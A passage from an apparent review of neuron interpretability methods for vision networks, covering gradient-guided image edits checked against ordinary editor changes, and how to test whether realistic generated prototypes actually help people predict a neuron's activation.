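D measures the difference between the two images, and λ sets how much that difference counts. If λ is too small, the result can drift towards an ordinary prototype, and if it is too large, the photograph barely changes. With a suitable value, the search exaggerates whatever the neuron responds to in that photograph, such as the feathers of a bird on a branch. Starting from different photographs can also reveal different facets of the neuron. If it responds to cats and cars, for example, the search might sharpen a cat's face in one photograph and the front of a car in another.

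In both techniques, the neuron's own gradient chooses the edit, so a change in activation is expected and proves little by itself. The useful evidence is what visibly changed. But the search may also have added a faint pattern that nobody notices, and this could be responsible for the effect. Researchers can check by making the visible change in another way, with an image editor that has no access to the neuron. In an invented example, the results might be:

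| Version of the photograph | Activation |
|---|---|
| Original, with a crab on sand | 2.2 |
| Sand removed by following the neuron's gradient | 0.1 |
| Sand replaced with gravel in an ordinary editor | 0.4 |
| Crab removed in an ordinary editor, sand kept | 2.0 |
| Sky changed in an ordinary editor | 2.1 |

Replacing the sand with gravel lowers the activation by 1.8, most of the 2.1 drop from the optimised edit, so the sand is the likely cause. If the gravel version had stayed at 1.9, the optimised edit would have to have worked mainly by changing something else. The edit to the sky shows that using the editor barely changes the neuron's activation.

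The researcher would still need to repeat this with other photographs, including some with sand but no crab. Edits also test only the properties that a person or a search changes. A neuron might respond to sand in these photographs and to something different in other images.

### Testing realistic prototypes

Most of the evidence from prediction tests, including VITAL's study, is about images made without a generator. The human studies of DiffExplainer, DEXTER and EnergyDPS used images from diffusion models, but participants rated, compared or described them instead of predicting a neuron's activation.

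*ProDG* (2026) includes a test that is closer to prediction, in which participants saw generated prototypes and chose which explanation better matched a photograph. Accuracy was lower for bird species, which look much alike. But the prototypes represent distinctive parts of a class of objects, not single neurons. Matching a photograph to a similar picture is also easier than predicting what a neuron will do.

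Realistic prototypes could do well in the two-photograph test, as photographs do, because they include the surroundings in which a feature usually appears. But they could also mislead participants. Wang and Ponce's BigGAN search produced a bird for a site that was probably responding to a curved edge. Someone who saw the bird would probably choose a photograph of a bird over one of a teapot, even if the teapot's handle activated the site more. The covered-photograph test would be more likely to expose this mistake, since the participant would expect the site to respond only to the whole bird.

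The check on paths through the network has a similar problem. A realistic prototype would probably pass more easily than a noisy one, because its textures and lighting resemble those of photographs. To find out how much of the similarity comes from the generator, researchers could run the same check on images the generator made without any signal from the neuron.

People's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood a prototype. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, although these features had the lowest click scores and people agreed least about what they showed. The differences in confidence were small, with averages ranging from 3.38 to 3.68 out of 5. Zimmermann and colleagues found that confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when the examples were photographs, but for two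 networks at most when they were optimised images.

Neither study tested realistic generated prototypes, where the problem could be worse because a sharp picture of a bird seems to need no further explanation, whereas a blurry pattern is obviously unclear. Researchers could measure this by giving some participants equally realistic prototypes made for a different neuron. If those participants were just as confident but did no better than chance, their confidence would come from the realism of the images rather than an understanding of the neuron.
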